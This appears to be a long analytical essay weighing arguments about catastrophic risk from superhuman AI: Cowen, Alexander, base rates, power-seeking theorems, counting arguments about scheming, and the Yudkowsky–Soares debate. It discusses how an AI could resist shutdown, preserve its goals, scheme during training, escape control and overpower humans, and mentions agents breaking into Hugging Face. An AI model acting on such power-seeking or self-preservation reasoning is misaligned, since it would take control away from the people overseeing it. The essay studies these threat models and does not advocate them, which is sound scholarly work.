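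A person can accept Cowen's conclusion that the United States should go ahead with AI without accepting his premise that nobody can predict the medium term. Suppose superhuman AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds it, and other countries will build it whatever the United States does. An American halt would then give up the benefits without reducing the risk, so even someone alarmed by the risk might want to go ahead. The premise also doesn't establish the conclusion. If nobody can predict the medium term, nobody can be sure that rivals would refuse to slow down or that the benefits of AI will be worth having. Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is in tension with his radical agnosticism.

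A reply on the blog For Our Posterity disputes Cowen's claim that no one can see ahead. According to the reply, Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, yet some people predicted it, and they are the ones now worried about controlling AI. This counts against his claim, but someone can be good at predicting how capable AI will become and bad at predicting what it will do to humanity.

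In later statements Cowen has kept his practical conclusion but sounded less agnostic. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarizes an interview in which he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. In March 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that the government might be tempted to slow AI down, but that America's enemies wouldn't. Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported him telling a conference that "AI will not bring mass unemployment". He could defend that forecast by pointing out that labor markets have absorbed many new technologies, but he would then be using knowledge of familiar things to predict the effects of AI, as people who expect catastrophe also claim to do. New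 Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) also notes that in a monograph from March 2026 he lamented that intuition no longer seems to work in economics, his own field.

In August 2026, Cowen asked in *Mistakes in financial economics* why people worried about AI don't buy put options, which pay out when share prices fall. He suggested that their intuitions may not match their stated views. The columnist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and then perhaps to kill everyone, and the first expectation matters more to an investor. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that there is little point in buying protection against extinction,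 because the sellers would not survive to pay out.

Cowen's answer, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), is to ask how anyone can be so well informed now about an end that will be so sudden and furtive. But a doctor can know that a patient's aneurysm is likely to burst without knowing the day. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect a series of visible disasters first, because they could collect their winnings before the end. Even so, their failure to buy put options shows at most that they don't fully believe what they say. If Cowen thinks their hesitation reveals a sound intuition about AI, he is relying on the kind of intuition that the domain argument discounts.

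### The ordinary expectation

Cowen never puts a number on "distant possibility". Someone defending a low number could start from how long humans have survived. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been 1% per century, their chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a trillion. Even at 0.1% per century, it would have been only about 5%, so the natural rate is probably lower still. A known weakness of this reasoning is that nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. And because none of those centuries contained a superhuman AI, this record is reassuring about natural risks such as volcanoes and plagues but provides very little evidence about AI.

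The defender therefore also needs some reason to think people can absorb powerful new things. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers one. The reviewer points out that people have always depended on things they didn't fully understand. Farmers grew food for millennia without knowing any biochemistry. Nobody designed or controls markets, yet they forecast scarcity through prices, move resources to where people value them most, and have made people rich. Complex systems like these often correct themselves. A superhuman AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to whatever it does, and it couldn't predict them perfectly either.

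This is a better argument than an appeal to past survival alone, because it explains why people might survive a change that nobody foresaw. But markets consist largely of people trading for their own benefit, so it isn't surprising that they have been good for people, and a system that didn't need people might not be. Societies have also tended to adapt only after being hurt. Cowen counts the Wars of Religion among the possible consequences of printing. This history is a reason to expect humanity to recover from a partial disaster, but only if there are survivors who are still in charge. The reviewer's claim that language models have no ability to act in the world is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

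The same reviewer invokes the maxim that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule gives this a precise meaning. If the engineer starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000, she needs evidence that is 999 times as probable if catastrophe is coming just to reach 50%. Evidence of 100 to 1 would bring her only to about 9%. Had she started at 10%, evidence of 9 to 1 would have brought her to 50%. So the burden of proof is heavy if the starting credence is low, and calling a claim extraordinary is only a way of saying that it is low. Someone else may think it extraordinary that humans could stay in control of a system that outperforms them at nearly everything, and demand extraordinary evidence for that. (Whether the law should make AI developers prove that their systems are safe is a separate question.)

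The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, applies a blunter rule, which is to ignore predictions and take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. He mentions the wild forecasts that esteemed scientists made about the Human Genome Project. His rule would help people avoid many false claims, but anyone who followed it would also ignore a true prediction of extinction until it was too late to act. The rule also excludes predictions that superhuman AI will be safe, since nobody can show that now either.

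Some people instead rely on forecasters. In an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with another group's 30.5%. She concludes that forecasts vary so widely "because we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. They may be, but our cluelessness doesn't support that view. The two groups were also forecasting different events. The lower figure was for human extinction by the end of this century, and the higher one was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200.

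Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The project also covers much smaller disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives. People will be able to check those forecasts, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger disasters. That would provide some evidence for the ordinary expectation. However, "below 5%" still allows for a risk that few people would call ordinary.

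### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a reply to Cowen's 2023 post. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander objected to this inference even though he thought people would probably survive; he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% at the time. He thought people had made the same mistake about timing when they assumed that advanced AI must be far off because nobody knew when it would arrive.

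He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but it would be foolish to infer from this that the ship won't kill anyone and can be ignored.

Alexander says he can't tell what the strong form of Cowen's argument is, so he considers three possible versions. One is that things that could kill humanity hardly ever do, and that in such an uncertain situation nobody can have an argument strong enough to overcome that base rate. Alexander replies that neither alien starships nor superhuman AI has a base rate, because neither has ever arrived.

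Or perhaps Cowen means that there are many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. The starship might carry scientists, missionaries, traders looking for uranium, or nobody alive. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities could put the chance of extinction at 1%, then halve it by listing another hundred. Alexander objects that the items on her list need not be equally likely or equally specific.

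Another problem with calling every scenario distant is that extinction could be likely even if every detailed story about it were very improbable. In bridge, any particular hand of 13 cards has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, but the chance of holding at least one ace is about 70%, because so many hands contain one. Extinction is more like holding at least one ace than like holding a particular hand.

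The last reading is that people should treat anything unproved as impossible. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans. Nobody had yet studied whether it did, and some doctors took the lack of evidence as a reason to relax.

The replies to the second and third readings succeed, and the starship shows that uncertainty by itself is no comfort. But the starship isn't a neutral example, because anyone who hears about it already knows that its builders can cross interstellar space and humans can't. Someone who finds a plain parcel on her doorstep may have just as little idea what is inside, but she is right not to be afraid, because she knows that parcels are usually harmless. In both cases, background knowledge determines how worried to be. The starship example doesn't show that superhuman AI is more like the starship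 than the parcel.

Alexander also leaves out most of Cowen's practical argument. He quotes the passage about distant possibilities and then the line about taking the plunge, without what Cowen says in between about China, the benefits and the lack of any stasis to return to. Cowen wrote that people face uncertainty either way and might as well gain something from it, not that everything would be fine. His argument is a stronger case for going ahead than any of Alexander's three readings, but it gives no reason to think catastrophe less likely.

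Cowen can also be read as making a stronger claim about belief. Alexander quotes his remark that destruction is easier to put into words but never answers it. In the same passage Cowen mentions the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate knowledge no single person has, so a market can be orderly even though nobody could describe how. Suppose most of what keeps a society going is similarly hard to describe, while the things that could break it are easy to picture. Then anyone who works through scenarios will find more dangers than safeguards, even where the safeguards are ample, and should trust their pessimism less. On this reading, Cowen is claiming that working through scenarios predictably overstates danger, rather than inferring safety from uncertainty.

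None of Alexander's three replies addresses this argument, but it has limits. Cowen says that destroying things is easier than creating them, and if that is true of the world as well as of storytelling, some of the extra dangers people think of are real. The hidden safeguards also developed among humans of roughly similar abilities, and may not work against something much more capable. Whether predictions of doom tend to be too gloomy depends partly on the record of past warnings. If the engineer discounts every scenario she has heard, she returns to her initial credence, so she still needs a reason for starting low.

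The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks different starting points explain much of the disagreement about AI. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though they had started with a probability of doom near 50% and needed evidence to lower it. He and others start with a low probability and need arguments to raise it. The evidence is too weak to move either group very far.

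Garfinkel has also noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. A person might reasonably give a 10% credence to several dangers on first hearing of them. Research then shows that most of the well-understood ones are less serious, but it can't do the same for AI, which stays near the top of the list. Garfinkel thinks the worry can still be justified, even though a skeptic could take this pattern as proof that it comes from ignorance. Someone can expect further research to reassure her and still be right to worry until it does. For example, she might think there is a 90% chance that research would lower her credence to 1% and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 91%. Her credence now should be the weighted average, 10%.

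### Inventions or successors

Alexander uses two base rates to show how little a base rate settles. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed humanity, so the rate for inventions is about 0%. By his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the earlier species died out each time, so the rate for successors is about 100%. Writers on the website LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

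Neither record is long enough to justify 0% or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of cases. That gives 1 in 102, or about 1%, for inventions, and 13 in 14, or about 93%, for successors. If the engineer is 90% sure that superhuman AI belongs with the inventions and 10% sure that it belongs with the successors, her credence in extinction is about 10%. To keep it below 2%, she has to be about 99% sure that superhuman AI belongs with the inventions.

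She would need to show that whatever made past inventions survivable also applies to superhuman AI. Most of the hundred inventions don't help her. The plough and the printing press couldn't have killed everyone however badly people used them, so their record is little evidence about something that might. Few inventions, perhaps only nuclear weapons and engineered germs, seem capable of killing everyone, and people have lived with those only for decades. A better reason for choosing this class is that people decide what to do with their inventions. They repair the ones that hurt them, regulate them or stop using them. AI belongs in the class for as long as people can do the same with AI, but those who expect catastrophe predict that people won't be able to.

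The successor class has problems too. No earlier species made its successor, as people would make an AI. The species didn't always compete to the death, either. Some populations may have evolved into the later species, *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have overlapped for hundreds of thousands of years, and Neanderthals left DNA in people living today. Most of the cases also come from the same branch of the family tree, so they aren't a dozen independent tests. Where one species did push out another, both were animals that natural selection had shaped to survive and breed, and they often needed the same food and land, whereas an AI company trains its systems to be useful to customers. So the class is a good guide only if a superhuman AI would also end up competing with humans for things humans need, and showing that requires an argument about what such a system would want. Alexander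 uses his dozen species to show that anyone who cites a base rate needs a reason for choosing it, and he doesn't claim they show that an AI would compete with humans.

The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that a future AI would be a more intelligent successor in the relevant sense. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than humans. The two have continued to argue since, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives Alexander's estimates of the risk of extinction as between one in five and one in three. If a system did outperform the best humans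 at nearly all cognitive tasks, it would be more capable than they are, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. Pinker's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that people will build superhuman AI than to feel safe if they do.

### Counting the possibilities

Someone who can't choose between reference classes might fall back on the principle of indifference and give every possibility an equal share. The trouble is that she first has to decide what counts as one possibility:

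| How she divides the future | Her credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A hundred scenarios, one of them catastrophic | 1% |
| Catastrophe, utopia, or something in between | 33% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% |
| Six independent conditions, all of them needed for catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Six independent conditions, all of them needed for survival | 98.4% |

She has the same evidence, or lack of it, in every row. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), illustrated this with a book of unknown color. If a person reasons that the book is either red or not red, she gives red a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, she gives one half to black and one half to blue, although the book can't be all three.

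The last two rows look more scientific because they come from breaking the problem into parts. Suppose catastrophe requires six things: people build superhuman AI, the system has goals of its own, those goals conflict with human survival, the developers' tests miss this, the system escapes their control, and no one else stops it. If she knows nothing about any of them and gives each a 50% chance, the chance of all six is (1/2)^6, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

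Suppose instead that survival requires six things: developers find a way to give AI the goals they intend, the method keeps working as systems improve, every leading company uses it, nobody steals a system and removes the safeguards, governments catch anyone who cheats, and people notice failures in time. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 1.6% and the chance of catastrophe is 98.4%.

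Both results also depend on treating the conditions as independent. If all six were sure to hold or fail together, the chance of all six holding would be 50%, and both calculations would give a 50% chance of catastrophe. The conditions are probably somewhat related. For example, a company careful enough to find a way to control its systems is also more likely to test them well.

Alexander relies on the principle himself. He says people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is whether bloxors are greeblic. That is reasonable for a nonsense question, since nobody knows enough about bloxors to divide the possibilities in any other way. But the statements that the aliens on his starship will kill everyone, try to convert everyone, or fly past to Venus aren't nonsense, and if each excludes the others, they can't all have a probability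 of 50%. Alexander is right that Cowen needs a specific case for calling extinction a distant possibility, but someone who starts at 50% needs one too.

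## The case for alarm: structural arguments that claim not to rest on intuition

The engineer's colleague can agree that untrained intuitions deserve little weight on either side and still expect catastrophe. He would say he relies on a structural argument, which predicts an outcome from general features of a situation, such as goals, competition or power, without predicting the steps. If that argument is sound, the symmetry objection doesn't undermine his view.

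### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky has long explained the idea with chess. In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what he meant by calling Garry Kasparov a better player than a lesser grandmaster. He was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would have guessed the same next move for both. But he could predict that Kasparov would win if they played each other.

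Yudkowsky and Soares begin *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by separating hard calls from easy calls. It is hard to predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be after ten minutes in hot tea, but easy to predict that the ice will melt. The book makes a call of each kind about AI in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, which describes the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". So the argument isn't refuted just because someone who accepts it can't say exactly how AI would kill everyone.

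The forecast about Kasparov works because the forecaster knows what Kasparov wants. If a grandmaster playing a nervous child wants the child to have fun, her skill doesn't predict who will win. The forecaster also knows that the players' goals conflict, since only one of them can win. When two people do a jigsaw puzzle together, the better one's skill helps the other.

He also knows how large the gap in skill is, because the Elo system rates chess players on their past results. Against someone rated D points lower, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The forecast also depends on how much skill matters in the game and on what each side starts with. In tic-tac-toe, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against anyone. A grandmaster who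 starts without her queen and both rooks will usually lose to a decent club player, and in a contest with an AI, humans would start with control of the power stations and the off switches.

We have no record of how much a superhuman AI's advantage would help it in a contest for control of the world, and nobody knows what such a system would want or whether its goals would conflict with ours. The chess example shows that the colleague doesn't need to foresee the AI's moves, but he still has to show that there would be a contest and that humans would be the AI's opponents.

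### The argument in steps

The structural argument tries to establish this without knowing the system's goals. In outline:

1. People will build superhuman AI that plans and acts to achieve goals.
2. Intelligence doesn't fix what an agent wants, and training won't reliably give the system goals compatible with human survival and control.
3. Whatever its goals, the system will probably do better by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
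4. This will bring it into conflict with humans, who use the same resources and could shut it down.
5. The system will win.

The support for these steps varies a lot in kind:

| Claim | Main support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| People will build such a system | Progress in AI so far | Observation, extended beyond what anyone has observed |
| Intelligence doesn't fix goals | Clever people want very different things, and there is no evident contradiction in a clever agent that wants something bizarre | Observation and intuition |
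| Training won't give it safe goals | Comparisons with evolution, and counts of possible goals | Analogy and intuition |
| Most goals favor gaining power | Mathematical models of decisions | Theorem about idealized agents |
| Power-seeking leads to conflict | What humans have done to other species | Analogy |
| The system wins | Chess and other unequal contests | Analogy |

The second step combines the claim that an AI could want anything with the claim that it probably won't want what we need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could want only to make paperclips. Because this thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't establish the second claim, which is about what is likely. To support that claim, the colleague needs some account of how AI systems acquire their goals.

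The third step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It is the only step for which anyone has offered a mathematical proof.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a hall with three rooms, A, B and C, and can settle in any of them. Its goal depends only on where it ends up and assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the four endings in some order, so there are 24 possible goals.

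| First move | Possible endings | Number of goals that make this move best |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Off | 6 |
| Right | Room A, room B or room C | 18 |

Three quarters of the goals favor going right, though none of them includes survival. The robot usually stays on because it can reach its preferred ending only while it is on. With 99 rooms instead of three, the share of goals that favor going right would be 99%.

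The particular scores don't matter. If a goal gives "off" the most points, swapping the scores for "off" and room A produces a goal that favors going right. Every goal that sends the robot left can therefore be paired with one that sends it right. The goals that favor rooms B and C are left over, and they also send the robot right.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states, its next state depends only on its current state and action, and a reward function gives each state a score. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones, the first action is best for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's scores are shuffled among the states, at least half of the shuffled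 versions that favor one action over the other favor the one with more options.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals. Suppose each ending gets a random score between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off has only one possible ending, whose score averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two endings can take the higher score, which averages 2/3, and with three endings the average is 3/4. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of states. So most ways of scoring the game would favor staying alive, even those that have nothing to do with eating dots.

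This is a real result, and it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about machines. What it shows about actual AI depends on its assumptions.

The most important assumption is that all the shuffled goals count equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others, because designers try to specify a good reward function. If the robot's maker wants it to switch itself off after work, she will give "off" the most points. The robot will then have one of the six goals that favor going left, and the theorem will still be true.

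The count also depends on the robot's options. If it could switch itself off in any of five places and cared which, there would be five "off" endings and three rooms, and five eighths of the goals would favor switching off. In the real world there are surely far more ways of being on than off, but that is a judgment about the world that the theorem does not supply.

Agents also don't always take the path that gives them the most power. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a state from which the agent can reach three endings, while a shorter path leads to only two of those endings. The longer path gives the agent more power, but the shorter path is better for two thirds of goals, because the agent already knows which ending it wants.

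Finally, the theorem covers only agents that always choose the best action in a finite environment that they can fully observe. Real AI systems rarely choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement of perfect choice and extends the result to a wide range of decision-makers that a change of goal can redirect, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes (how good each outcome is, weighted by its probability). Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, predicting that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward function used in training. Whether they do optimize it is a separate question, and Turner later came to regard these theorems as irrelevant to how neural networks turn out.

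The choice at the fork doesn't involve any humans, either. The paper conjectures that power-seeking agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but says that nobody yet formally understands when or why they would disempower anyone. It also warns that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suggests that the claim may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more, however, about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This helps the colleague, who thinks a superhuman AI would be such an agent.

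### Gallow's weaker result

The robot at the fork cares only about where it ends up. Gallow drops this restriction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly drawn desires that may concern its own actions as well as their results. For example, Sia might be calculating the digits of pi and dislike interrupting that work to seize other people's computers.

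When Sia chooses between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With three or more acts, it has a small bias toward those that leave less to chance. The value of an act whose outcome is certain depends on one random desire, which may be very strong or very weak. The value of a risky act is an average over many desires, so it usually falls near the middle, which makes the act less likely to rank first. In one illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

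More patterns appear when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, but the prizes come one per day and the game ends when it takes one. On the first day it will probably wait, because the chance that it likes the first prize best is only one in five. This agrees with the theorem about the robot. Sia also tends to preserve its own desires. If it keeps them, it can choose between A and B, and if it changes them, it will end up with A. The first path offers the better of two outcomes and the second offers only one, so if its desires for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a related claim, that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

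But a bias toward having more choices can work against survival. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Since playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, the other items on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. In an online discussion of a draft, he added that two biases affect whether Sia chooses a plan to gain power. Sia is more likely to choose such a plan because there are more of them, but less likely because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would usually be stronger.

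He also separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources would be useful to an agent, and that the agent would pursue them. Having a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require sacrifices and would probably fail. Similarly, resources might be useful to Sia without being worth the trouble of getting them. Gallow argues that anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence is already assuming something about Sia's desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and finds fault with the accounts on offer.

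Gallow concludes that random desires give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be very unlikely to do either.

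That comparison is less comforting than it looks because it treats extermination as one act among a billion, when many plans might kill people as a side effect. Sia could be unlikely to choose any particular one of those plans and still be likely to choose one of them. Gallow's results don't show what share of plans would be dangerous, but they do show that the math alone doesn't make the share large, even if the colleague is allowed to assume random desires. Gallow grants that assumption only for the sake of argument, and remarks that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do the task than to want something picked at random.

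### Counting goals

If AI systems' goals aren't drawn at random, the colleague needs another reason to expect bad ones. He might offer a counting argument. Many goals would lead a system to perform well in training, and only a few of those are compatible with human survival, so training will probably produce one of the others.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers a version of the counting argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. His version concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks can't learn.

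Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and its developers trained it on 992. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems, right or wrong, has more than 430 million digits, and the share that get even half of them right is too small for ordinary software to compute. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the 992 examples, the network would do very badly on new problems, but networks trained on those examples do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks also exist by deliberately producing some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These were often very similar to good networks, but ordinary training avoids them.

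A large number of bad possibilities doesn't make a bad result likely. Belrose and Pope blame the mistaken inference on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility and gave contradictory answers when applied to the future as a whole. Barnett and colleagues point out that most of the possible motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous, but nobody concludes that a coworker who brings some is probably trying to poison people.

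Some replies under the essay defend a better kind of counting, which counts a network's possible settings instead of the functions it could learn. A setting is one choice of values for the network's many adjustable numbers, and many different settings can implement the same function. Simple functions have more settings, so this method predicts that networks will learn simple patterns like addition, and the parody doesn't apply to it. But it makes the colleague's job harder, because he now has to show that among the settings training is likely to reach, more have dangerous goals than safe ones, and nobody knows how to measure that. One defender argues that a randomly chosen goal is simple to specify. If so, simplicity doesn't favor the goals that people want.

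An experiment raised in the same discussion supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignore the coin, which shows that training can instill the wrong goal while the agent appears to perform well. However, when they moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange habits would also have fitted those games.

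Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of AI systems spontaneously starting to scheme is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is lower than their parody alone can justify. The parody undercuts the counting argument without showing that scheming is unlikely, so to get to 0.1% they need evidence that training favors harmless systems. They offer some, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. This evidence is relevant, but it hardly seems strong enough for odds of a thousand to one.

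*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, takes a middle position. It compares random goals to a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how it is drawn, so "random" means nothing without a specified procedure. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. Nobody knows yet how easily training produces AI that doesn't kill people.

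One commenter defends the counting argument, but his own estimates show that it contributes little compared with what training does. He puts the chance that a randomly assembled superintelligence would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999, a figure he admits just popped into his head. He thinks that starting from a network trained on human text raises the chance to about 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%.

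Yudkowsky and Soares support their view of training with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who survived and had children, but nobody could have predicted from this that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks, directly adjusts every number in the network. Barnett and colleagues compare gradient descent to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly think so too.

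They are right about the difference, but their own analogy also has a weakness. A child already has a human brain, which may be why upbringing works so predictably. Choosing between the two analogies requires judging which similarities matter, and this step relies on intuition more than any other in the argument.

### Conflict and defeat

Even an AI with strange goals and a use for resources might leave people alone. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and that humans are both a resource and a possible threat. This is plausible for a goal that has no limit. Gallow's counterexample is an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, which taking over the world would delay. He also notes that an AI might find people useful, depending on its desires.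 The colleague's case therefore depends on the system having large, open-ended goals and finding it easier to push humans aside than to work with them. Human treatment of other species shows that this can happen, but humans have also kept some species, such as dogs, rather than pushing them aside.

For the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction and the time when it could do both. They conclude that any method of keeping it safe has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues deny that there would be a sharp line between the two. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

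That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes a sudden jump. But Microsoft consists of people, who would mostly refuse to join a plot against humanity, so its good behavior isn't much evidence about an organization of machines. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a gradual transition wouldn't help either. If people raised hostile dragons, they say, the speed of growth would hardly matter, because the mature dragons would all turn on their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. The domain argument is the same objection applied to the engineer's sense of the absurd, so if the colleague accepts that argument, they have to take this reply seriously too.

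### The charge that the theory can't be tested

Barnett and colleagues make a more general complaint. They have an obvious interest in the answer, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and their essay opens by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world. This interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it.

Some critics ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, so that people can test it before relying on it. This wouldn't require producing an unfriendly superintelligence. Astronomers can't check their prediction that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but they have tested the underlying theory on other stars. The critics call a theory of AI "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about systems that nobody has built. They also suspect Yudkowsky and Soares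 of adjusting their theory to fit each new observation.

This is a good reason not to give the theory credit it hasn't earned. If it fits everything chatbots have done exactly as well as its rivals do, the chatbots' record gives the colleague no reason to raise his credence in it. He also can't count an AI's bad behavior as support for the theory if he would have found a way to explain good behavior, which rules out a common use of the 2026 incidents. But he has no reason to lower his credence either. Barnett and colleagues can get from "untested" to "improbable" only if the theory started with low credence or has failed a test.

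They do claim that it has failed one, since millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems to seem friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of what the systems want. It is difficult to say how much good behavior under training and testing can establish.

The complaint also applies to confident forecasts of safety. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. Their evidence is that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But none of those models could have defeated an attempt to fix it, and the dispute is about systems that could. A forecast that the method will keep working is as hard to test in advance as a forecast that it will stop. *Counting arguments in AI safety* expresses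 doubt about both optimists and pessimists who claim to predict the motives of future AI with certainty.

The forecast that extends the trend has a slight advantage over the one that predicts a break in it, because a trend deserves some credit until someone gives a reason to expect it to end. The structural argument is supposed to be that reason, so the prediction of a break depends on whether the argument's steps are sound.

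### Near-certainty or a substantial credence

Suppose that people do build superhuman AI with goals of its own. The colleague then needs four more claims: that its goals are incompatible with human survival and control, that it seeks power, that this leads to conflict with humans, and that humans lose. If he has the same credence in each, given the ones before it, his credence in catastrophe by this route is that number multiplied by itself four times over:

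| Credence in each of the four claims | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 32% | 1% |

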